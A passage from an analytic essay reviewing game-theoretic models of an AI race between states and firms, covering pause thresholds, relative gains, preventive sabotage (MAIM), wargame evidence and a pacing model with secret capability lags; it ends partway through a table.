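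In the preprint's model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If control is lost, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. A state that pauses takes full precautions (*s* = 1), and one that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins (*s* = 0.85). Racing also makes a state faster, but how much this helps depends on σ, which the preprint calls technological uncertainty. When σ is small, a state with a slight edge nearly always wins, and when it is large, the outcome is closer to a coin toss.

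Write *b* for (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost from racing, and *L* for the chance that a state would lose if both made the same choice. Each state then has two thresholds. It will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ *WL*(1 − exp(−*b*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

and it will pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ *sWL*(exp(*b*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1

For equal rivals (*L* = 0.5) with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, *b* is 1.5. The first threshold comes to 1.6 and the second to 8.9. Mutual pausing is therefore stable once a catastrophe costs about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and racing stops being an equilibrium at about 8.9 times. One state's payoffs on either side of these lines are:

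| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

Roussel and colleagues call the left-hand column Preemption, where the only stable outcome is that both race. They call the middle column Trust, which is their name for the stag hunt, and the right-hand column Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing any assurance.

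The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and *C* is 3. The frontrunner pauses even if the other state races, because its threshold for doing so is only 1.4. The laggard would join a pause only if *C* were above 3.6, so it races and raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leading state is therefore the cautious one, whereas in the build-or-pause model the favourite might refuse a pause at low levels of danger because it expected to win the race.

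The difference comes from what a pause means. In this model, states that pause continue development with full precautions, and one of them always ends up with a safe superintelligence. Mutual pausing is therefore worth 0.5 to each of two equal rivals, and a frontrunner gives up little by agreeing to it. The kind of moratorium that the preprint defends would leave both states without a superintelligence. If that outcome were also worth 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.3, because a state that broke the moratorium would face no competitor and would be sure to finish first.

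The upper threshold exists only because a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first with a safe system. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, and when *C* is large enough, that reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning. If a state that paused had no chance of winning, pausing against a racer would not reduce the chance of catastrophe. The upper threshold would then vanish, and both states racing would be an equilibrium at any *C*, as in the RAND model.

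The figure of 15 per cent is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues defend it by noting that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed put the chance of outcomes about that bad at 10 per cent or more. Their conclusion is sensitive to this figure because it sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. At 5 per cent, the two thresholds are 2.9 and 5.2. At 30 per cent, they are 0.6 and 21. A more dangerous race makes an agreement to pause easier to sustain, but it also makes a race harder to leave once it has begun, since a state that drops out falls further behind.

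A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. With *W* at 0.7, they are 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 while *W* stays at 1 also lowers them, to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the contest. In the equations, somebody always builds superintelligence, which doesn't quite fit the preprint's description of σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

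The Leuven group also wrote a plain-language version, *The Selfish Moratorium*, published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. It says that a pause becomes rational when the expected payoff of racing "turns negative". In the model, a pause becomes rational before that point. At the lower threshold, racing alone is still worth 0.5, and its value turns negative only when *C* passes 5.7. A state can have good reason to pause even when racing has a positive expected payoff, because pausing together has a higher one.

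Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. Both texts argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded. This is decent evidence that people worry more than they did, but it reveals little about which side of the threshold anyone is on. *C* is measured against the value of winning, which governments and investors have also come to rate more highly over the same years, so the ratio may not have changed.

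### One belief behind both numbers

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger and the prize are linked, whereas so far we have treated them as quantities a modeller can set separately. They grant Aschenbrenner's premise of a decisive military advantage and ask what else it would imply.

They argue that AI would have to improve very suddenly for the first superintelligence to overpower every other military. If it improved gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. But AI is also hardest to control after a sudden jump, because methods that work on one generation may fail on a much more capable one, and there would be little time to invent new ones. The system would probably also need to pursue goals by itself to be of much military use, and people would have to specify those goals correctly. The conditions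 for a decisive advantage therefore also make loss of control more likely. They would make it more dangerous too, because a system that could defeat any military could defeat that of the country that built it.

In RAND's terms, *c* grows with *A* − *B*, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention but do not model. If a prize twice as large comes with a catastrophe that is twice as likely and twice as bad, *c* quadruples. In the earlier example, *c* was 10 and the line was at 16, so the countries were in a prisoner's dilemma. Doubling the winner's advantage moves the line to 32 but raises *c* to 40, so the game becomes a stag hunt and racing becomes less attractive. This result depends on the danger growing faster than the prize, which cannot continue indefinitely because the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 100 percent and extinction cannot get any worse.

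Aschenbrenner expects the same sudden jump and calls it extremely dangerous. His answer would be to build a lead, because he thinks only a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down in the middle of the jump without being overtaken. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a lead would survive, since rivals could steal the work or attack the project before it was finished. They add that even a controlled superintelligence might end democracy in the winning country, because the few people controlling it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That risk lowers the value of winning for the country, but not for the people in charge.

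#### What states want

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their conclusion also assumes defensive realism, the view that states want above all to survive and do not seek dominance for its own sake. Such a state gains almost nothing by building a superintelligence while its rival holds back, because it was already safe. The value of winning in the build-or-pause model would then be close to zero, and even a small danger would make restraint the better choice.

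The assumption is fair to use against people who say America must race to protect itself, but it does not fit everyone in the debate. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". A government that wanted superiority and not just safety would value winning more, so it would take a larger danger to hold it back.

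Even a state that wants only to survive may accept a risk of human extinction. In the paper's example, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it does not build one, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It counts both as the worst possible outcome, so it builds. For the United States to prefer holding back, an agreement would only have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent, not eliminate it.

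The paper's own payoff table, in the December 2024 version, does not show a trust dilemma. It gives 10 to each state if both cooperate and 1 to each if both defect, but a state that cooperates alone gets 2 while the one that defects gets 0. With those numbers a state should cooperate whatever the other does, and no trust is necessary. The text says the opposite, that if one player defects, the other does better to defect too. The two entries are probably the wrong way round. Exchanging them gives the game that the text describes:

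| Corrected trust dilemma | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state in this game should cooperate if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of cooperating. Katzke and Futerman argue that, in general, the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so that inspections could be far from perfect. This is true if the gap widens only because racing has become more dangerous. In the RAND model, the required confidence is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which is 64 per cent when the numerator is 16 and *c* is 25. If the prize and the danger both doubled, it would still be 64 per cent. A decisive advantage raises both, so it does not by itself reduce the confidence a state needs to cooperate.

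### Doubts about the prize

*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, a premise that Katzke and Futerman grant. Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, draw on the paper in treating the size of the winner's advantage as variable. If the technology spreads well enough to raise the value of being second from 20 to 80, RAND's line falls from 16 to 4. If followers could copy the leader's work cheaply enough to come out ahead, there would be no reason to accelerate even without any danger.

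The prize could be smaller than Aschenbrenner expects. The gains may come mostly from using AI across an economy, as they did with earlier general technologies, and the country that invents the best system is not always the one that uses it best. Theft would also shrink the lead. Aschenbrenner says that poor security at American laboratories makes it trivial for China to infiltrate them, and that China could steal both the finished systems and the methods for building them. He concludes that America must lock the laboratories down, but until it does, much of what it spends on racing will also fund China's AI.

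Iraq also had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at its enemy's mercy, however old its tanks are. Aschenbrenner anticipates this objection. He writes that no "godlike" advances are needed, because a lead of a few decades in ordinary technology was enough in the Gulf. Better sensors could find submarines that are now hidden, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he thinks older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

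This is a serious reply about conventional forces, but it is weaker on nuclear weapons, as one of his own examples shows. He mentions an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which 99 per cent were reportedly intercepted, leaving three. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, those three could have destroyed three cities, and Katzke and Futerman think the United States would not risk losing even one in a war with China that it expected to win. A country trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to succeed almost perfectly, at the first attempt, with methods it could not have tested on a real opponent. Superintelligence might make this possible, but a government would have to be very sure of success before the advantage was decisive in the sense that the argument for racing requires.

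Rivals may also disagree about what the prize is. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading them through its economy. Suppose both value being first at 100, but the United States values being second at 20 and China values it at 70. China's line is then at 6, while the United States' is still at 16. If *c* is 10, China would prefer to stay at the baseline as long as the United States did, but the United States accelerates anyway, and China then does better to follow. The government that values the prize more therefore leads both to accelerate, even if it has overestimated the prize.

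The danger can be shared even if the prize is doubtful, although Katzke and Futerman derive much of the danger from the prize. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be terrible, but an AI doesn't need that ability to do terrible harm. The self-replicating hacking program that Wright describes could shut down hospitals and power grids in both countries and still leave their missiles in working order. With dangers of that kind, both countries stand to lose a great deal, and neither has a decisive victory to gain.

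## Relative position and fear of a rival's breakthrough

A government can see the danger clearly and still refuse to pause, because it wants to outdo its rival as well as do well itself. A government that is falling behind also worries that the leader will soon be too strong to resist, and it may decide to wreck the leader's project while it still can.

### Do states care about position?

Around 1990, scholars of international relations argued over whether concern about relative position keeps states from cooperating. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) replied to theorists who thought that states would cooperate once institutions could stop them from cheating. Grieco argued that a state may turn down a deal even if it expects everyone to keep it. No higher authority protects states, so a partner that gains more from the deal may later use that advantage to threaten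 them. He wrote a state's utility as its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. He expected *k* to be larger between adversaries than between long-standing allies, especially over security.

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) accepts that a strong concern for relative position can prevent cooperation when only two states are involved, but finds that this effect weakens quickly as the number of states grows. If two countries out of ten make a deal that benefits them equally, neither falls behind the other and both gain on the remaining eight. This finding gives little reason for optimism about AI, where the United States and China have few serious competitors. Countries that join a pause in AI development, unlike those that join a trade deal, also lose ground to those that stay outside.

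Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), built a model in which states care only about their own welfare, but a state that gains more in one round may be able to use force against the other in the next. The state that would fall behind refuses the deal if fighting would do little damage, but the same two states can cooperate if fighting would be ruinous. In this model, a gap matters only as far as the leader can exploit it. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's collection of commissioned papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, Powell's reasoning implies that each country could tolerate a considerable lead by the other.

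### Position in the build-or-pause model

The build-or-pause model shows how much a concern for relative position can matter. Here its payoffs measure only material gains and losses. Each country's utility is its own payoff plus *k* times its lead in payoff over the rival, which is Grieco's formula rearranged.

If A builds alone, it gets 1 − 10*q* and B gets −1 − 8*q*, so A's lead is 2(1 − *q*). Its utility is 1 − 10*q* + 2*k*(1 − *q*). A mutual pause brings 0 and no lead. The two are equal, and the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, at

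*q*\* = (1 + 2*k*) / (10 + 2*k*)

| Concern for position (*k*) | Danger needed for a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 50% |

A 20 per cent danger was enough for a stag hunt when neither country cared about position. With *k* at 1, it no longer is:

| *q* = 0.2, *k* = 1 | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −4.2, 0.6 |
| A builds | 0.6, −4.2 | −1.8, −1.8 |

The crossover rises because concern for position makes winning more attractive but doesn't make catastrophe any worse, since a catastrophe that ruins both countries leaves neither ahead. In Kalai and Kalai's terms, this concern multiplies the conflict part of the game by 1 + 2*k* and leaves the common part unchanged. A state that cared only about position would regard extinction as a draw and would build unless catastrophe were certain.

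The concern also makes trust harder to establish where the game is still a stag hunt. If the danger is 30 per cent, a country with *k* at 0 should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 26 per cent likely to pause. With *k* at 1, that threshold rises to 78 per cent.

Grieco described states as defensive, concerned with not falling behind, but his formula also counts a lead as a gain. If the formula counted only a shortfall, the crossover would stay at 10 per cent however large *k* was, because a country that builds alone is never behind. The country would still need more confidence before pausing (62 per cent instead of 44, at a 20 per cent danger with *k* at 1). Reassurance could therefore work on a defensive rival where it would fail on one that wanted the lead for its own sake.

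Relative position can also cause trouble after rivals reach an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Before superintelligence arrives, lesser AI makes both economies grow very fast. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the two economies started out equal, and America's grew by 150 per cent a year while China's grew by 100 per cent, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. China would be about a thousand times richer than before but still at America's mercy, which could restart an arms race. The plan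 therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

### Survival and position

The usual reply is that relative position is worth nothing to a state that no longer exists. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who points out that states cannot exist without humanity, so a threat to humankind is also a threat to national survival. Grieco's own reasoning supports this reply. States watch the gap because they fear for their security, and a state that risks extinction to widen the gap endangers the security it is trying to protect. In the model, putting survival first means giving catastrophe a much lower value. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is only about 8 per cent, even with *k* at 4.

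Katzke and Futerman accept Sears's premise but not his conclusion that realist states ought to remove such threats. A state may think that its rival is more likely to destroy it than its own AI is, as in their example of a 10 per cent danger against a 20 per cent one. Officials may also not rank survival first. During the Cold War some Americans said "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a serious risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Faced with the fear that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

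The slogan and Compton's remark imply different values for losing. This difference does not move the crossover, but it changes how much a country must trust its rival. If losing the race is as bad as extinction, with both valued at −9, a country with *k* at 0 that faces a 20 per cent danger must be 80 per cent confident that its rival will pause, rather than 44 per cent.

### A promise that the leader cannot make

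Fearon described the underlying problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). When power is about to shift, the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong.

A made-up example shows how this can lead to war between countries that would both prefer peace. A and B divide 100 units of wealth each year for ten years. They are equally strong today, so a war now would give each an even chance of taking all 1,000 units, at a cost of 100 units apiece. War is therefore worth 400 units to each. But A will have a superintelligence in a year, and after that it can take whatever it likes. Even if A gives B all 100 units this year, B can expect nothing in the other nine, so B attacks because 400 is more than 100. Both would do better with an equal split for all ten years, which would give each of them 500 units.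 A would agree to that split now, but B has no reason to believe that A would keep to it.

Katzke and Futerman think a country well behind in the race might see its position this way. It could use hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. The leader can avoid this danger only if its rivals have not understood what superintelligence means, do not know about its project, or still think they can win. The race exists because the rivals have understood, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Rivals must therefore still think they can win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, since a lead long enough to allow for caution is also long enough to frighten the other side into attacking.

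A shared danger gives both countries a reason to pause together, but it also gives whichever falls behind another reason to attack a rival that keeps building. In the build-or-pause model, a country that pauses while its rival builds gets −1 if the AI is perfectly safe and −2.6 at a 20 per cent danger. Stopping the rival would bring its payoff back to 0, so the more dangerous the AI, the more the country gains from a successful attack.

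Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that the danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that faster development could make relations more stable. Her argument would count against plans that prolong this period. But a short transition leaves less time to make the AI safe or to negotiate, and in the example above B attacks because the shift is so sudden.

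### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think the urge to sabotage whichever state leads in AI could keep the peace. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. Since each state knows that its own attempt would meet the same response, each has a reason not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

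The attacks could begin with spying and hidden tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and end with physical strikes. To keep the conflict under control, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make the order of escalation clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough transparency for a rival to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI.

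MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as relying on *preventive* sabotage. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM a country has to strike first, at a rival that has so far only trained an AI model. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that such a threat is not credible, and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience instead.

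The attacker also has to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to track each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellite photographs can reveal a new data centre but not a better algorithm running in an old one. A false alarm could start a conflict over a harmless project, while a missed breakthrough would make the threat useless. Wildeford is also sceptical of the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

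MIRI's *Refining MAIM* looks for changes to MAIM that would meet the conditions for deterrence. It compares MAIM with an older proposal in which countries sign an agreement to limit AI and are willing to bomb a data centre that violates it. Both depend on a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. The older proposal has the advantage that countries can define the limit in a treaty before anyone crosses it.

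In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. They are probably right that states would be inclined to threaten sabotage, but a state may have good reason to sabotage its rival without its threat being strong enough to make the rival stop.

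In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper from June 2026, Root models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

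This agrees with the build-or-pause model. The result on repeated play is more surprising, because in the model by Abraham and colleagues the prospect of punishment in later rounds made restraint easier. One possible explanation is that a breakthrough or a successful first strike might leave the victim unable to punish later, so the prospect of punishment would not deter. Root claims only that cumulative risks could make cooperation possible. His paper shows how a common threat might end mutual sabotage, but not that today's threat is large enough to do so.

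### Forty-three simulated races

People acting out an AI race have often behaved much as these models predict. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise they designed and ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and in at least 39 of them some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

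Spying and theft of AI secrets were among the most common actions in the games. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind, usually a government allied with a company, attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that building up cyber power harmed stability more than building up ordinary military power, possibly because teams could hide their cyber build-ups.

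Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and cheating was harder the more work had gone into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator also offered a team that was about to deploy its most advanced system the chance to delay for safety. No team ever did, although many players knew the risks well and company teams had spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. Games tended to go better when players paused earlier, before AGI was within reach.

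Players representing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those representing the American one, and some safe projects still led to war because the other side feared permanent domination. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees each government's independence whoever finishes first. With such a guarantee, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory. But they also asked what would stop the winner from breaking its promise, the same problem Fearon raised. They tentatively suggest building the guarantee into the AI system itself and letting the other side inspect it, which would open each country's most sensitive project to its rival.

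Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that a runner-up would attack, but the evidence is fairly weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invented the rules, judged the players' actions and wrote up their own impressions. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give few counts, so it is unclear how many "quite a few" means. They call the game implicitly zero-sum. Most of the players were American or European, including those who played Chinese leaders, and no real country was at stake. The games do show that well-informed people can persuade themselves to attack, or to skip a safety delay, even after hours of discussing the shared danger.

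### When a threat of sabotage restrains

The build-or-pause model can also show when such a threat would work. Suppose the danger of catastrophe is 5 per cent, neither country cares about its relative position, and country B is pausing. If nobody interferes, A's project is worth 0.5 to A and −1.4 to B. Now suppose B can attack the project, with a 40 per cent chance of success. If the attack succeeds, A loses data centres worth 0.2 and B returns to 0. The attack also has a chance *w* of starting a war as bad as an AI catastrophe, worth −9 to each country.

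If B is going to attack, A expects 0.22(1 − *w*) − 9*w* from building, compared with 0 from pausing. B expects −0.84(1 − *w*) − 9*w* from attacking, compared with −1.4 from doing nothing. There are three possible results:

- If the chance of war is below 2.4 per cent, A builds and B sabotages it.
- If it is between 2.4 and 6.9 per cent, A pauses, because B would attack and A would lose by it on average.
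- If it is above 6.9 per cent, attacking is too dangerous for B, so A builds undisturbed.

Sabotage supports restraint only when it carries a moderate chance of war, and largely because of that chance. When the chance is small, the result resembles Root's mutual sabotage and the constant hacking in the simulation games. When it is large, Mazarr's objection applies and nobody believes the threat. An attack with an 80 per cent chance of success would deter A even without any risk of war, but few governments could be that sure of disabling a well-protected project whose most valuable product is an easily copied file.

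The middle range depends on how dangerous the AI is and how much the countries care about position:

| | Chance of war at which the threat restrains A |
|---|---|
| 5% danger, *k* = 0 | 2.4% to 6.9% |
| 8% danger, *k* = 0 | 0.4% to 8.2% |
| 5% danger, *k* = 1 | 12% to 20% |

A greater shared danger makes B's threat to attack effective over a wider range of conditions, since A has less to gain by building and B has more to gain by stopping it. When A cares about its position relative to B, only a much higher chance of war will deter it. In every case, the result also depends on both governments judging these gains and risks correctly. If A wrongly thinks that B is bluffing, A builds and B attacks, creating the risk of war that was meant to deter A. Such mistakes are likely when the project is secret and the line that would trigger an attack is undefined, so MAIM looks like a poor substitute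 for an agreement.

Sabotage might work better for enforcing an agreement, because inspectors could then see what they were protecting. Plan A has a version of this called "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of the other country's forces. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy its computing power.

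Friedman doubts that this would be stable. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas these data centres would be easy to destroy and worth a great deal of money. In a crisis, each government would be tempted to seize or destroy the other's before losing its own, and a false alarm could be enough to prompt an attack. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* identifies another risk. The plan pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed late, software progress would restart with about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030. A country that feared a sudden breakthrough in 2030 would then have much more reason to strike quickly.

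Reducing the harm a breakthrough could do to the country without it may be safer. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. In the build-or-pause model, the winner gains what the loser loses, so better defences also reduce the winner's gain. If they cut it to a fifth of its size, the crossover would fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. At a 5 per cent danger, A would then have no reason to build alone, and B would not need to threaten A. Defences that strong may be impossible against a superintelligence, but they are more plausible against the less powerful systems that come before it.

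## Trust, monitoring and slowing down together

Even when the danger is large enough to make the AI race a stag hunt, neither country will pause unless it thinks the other will. The build-or-pause model shows how confident each country has to be.

As before, building gains A (1 − *q*)*W* whatever B does, but costs it *q*|*D*| in added danger if B pauses. If A thinks that B will pause with probability *p*, it should pause when *p* × *q*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. The confidence A needs is therefore

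*p*\* = (1 − *q*)*W* / (*q*|*D*|)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives:

| Danger (*q*) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

These figures come from the model's invented payoffs, not from a study of governments. They suggest that a danger barely large enough to create a stag hunt would do little to help countries coordinate in practice, because each would have to be almost certain that the other would pause. A country needs less assurance to pause as the danger grows, and less still if a second AI adds to the danger. If the loser's failed AI had a 50 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the confidence needed at a 20 per cent danger would fall from 44 per cent to about 7 per cent.

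Distrust can also be self-reinforcing. Suppose each country thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other's leaders will build whatever happens. A can then be at most 60 per cent confident that B will pause. If the danger is 15 per cent, A needs 63 per cent confidence, so it builds. B can work this out and builds too, even if its leaders would gladly have paused. If the danger were 20 per cent, an agreement would be possible despite the same suspicion.

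A country might gain confidence by learning about its rival's intentions, which is part of what Wright hopes "organic transparency" will achieve. It could also watch what the rival does and keep the ability to respond.

### Two firms that can change speed

A single choice between building and pausing leaves out most of what real rivals could do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. They ask when firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. The model has four parts:

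- Each firm's capability grows at a speed it chooses, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.
- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and it ends both firms' profits for good.
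- A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. α is larger than β, so both earn more if they advance together.

When both firms pace, they advance at speed *g* and stay exactly on the threshold, where there is no danger.

For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and *g* be 0.5, and let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both pace. Allowing for disaster, the expected growth rate from racing is 1 minus the hazard, so if the hazard is below 0.5, both firms expect to earn more by racing together than by pacing together. In general, the cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β).

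The cutoff is higher for a firm that is on the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. Racing instead of pacing adds (1 − *g*)α, which equals 1 here, to the firm's own growth rate, but pacing lets it avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard is above 1, the firm does better to slow down for a while, even though it expects nothing in return.

| Hazard | Stable patterns |
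|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

For the case in the last row, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium and that their pacing strategy is one, but they do not show that every equilibrium is safe.

The middle row resembles a stag hunt, and the top row is closer to deadlock. Below a hazard of 0.5, the firms have no shared interest in slowing down, because a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. Everyone else might still want them to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

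Threats cannot solve the problem in the top row. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the prospect of punishment made restraint possible at a much lower level of danger. Here the worst punishment a firm can face is its rival racing, and below a hazard of 0.5 both firms would rather race together than pace together. Between 0.5 and 1 the threat works, and both firms can pace on the understanding that if either speeds up, both will race from then on.

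Faster safety work makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. Patience usually helps too. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, it is greatest late in a race, and a patient firm gives more weight to later harm.

It may be too late to pace for firms that are already well above the threshold. They would first have to pause until safety work caught up, losing growth while their existing systems remained dangerous. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two equally capable firms will wait if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, and race if it would take longer. This fits the simulated races run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which tended to end better when players paused early.

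### The cost of finding out late

This assumes that each firm can see immediately how fast the other is going. In practice, AI companies have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L*, during which a new capability stays secret. The firm then deploys it, and it begins to affect profits and danger. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race for time *L* before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can never close because both now race at the same top speed.

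Let the hazard be 0.9 and the discount rate *r* be 3. Relative to starting profits, pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 0.40, and racing together is worth 0.345. A firm that cheats expects

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

The first term is what the firm earns before its rival finds out, and the second is what it earns afterwards. If the lag is 0.2, cheating is worth 0.372 and the firm does better to keep pacing. If the lag is 1, cheating is worth 0.410 and gives the firm a permanent lead of 0.5. Until a disaster happens, that lead makes its profits 65 per cent higher than in an even race.

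Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, which is therefore the longest that pacing can survive. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
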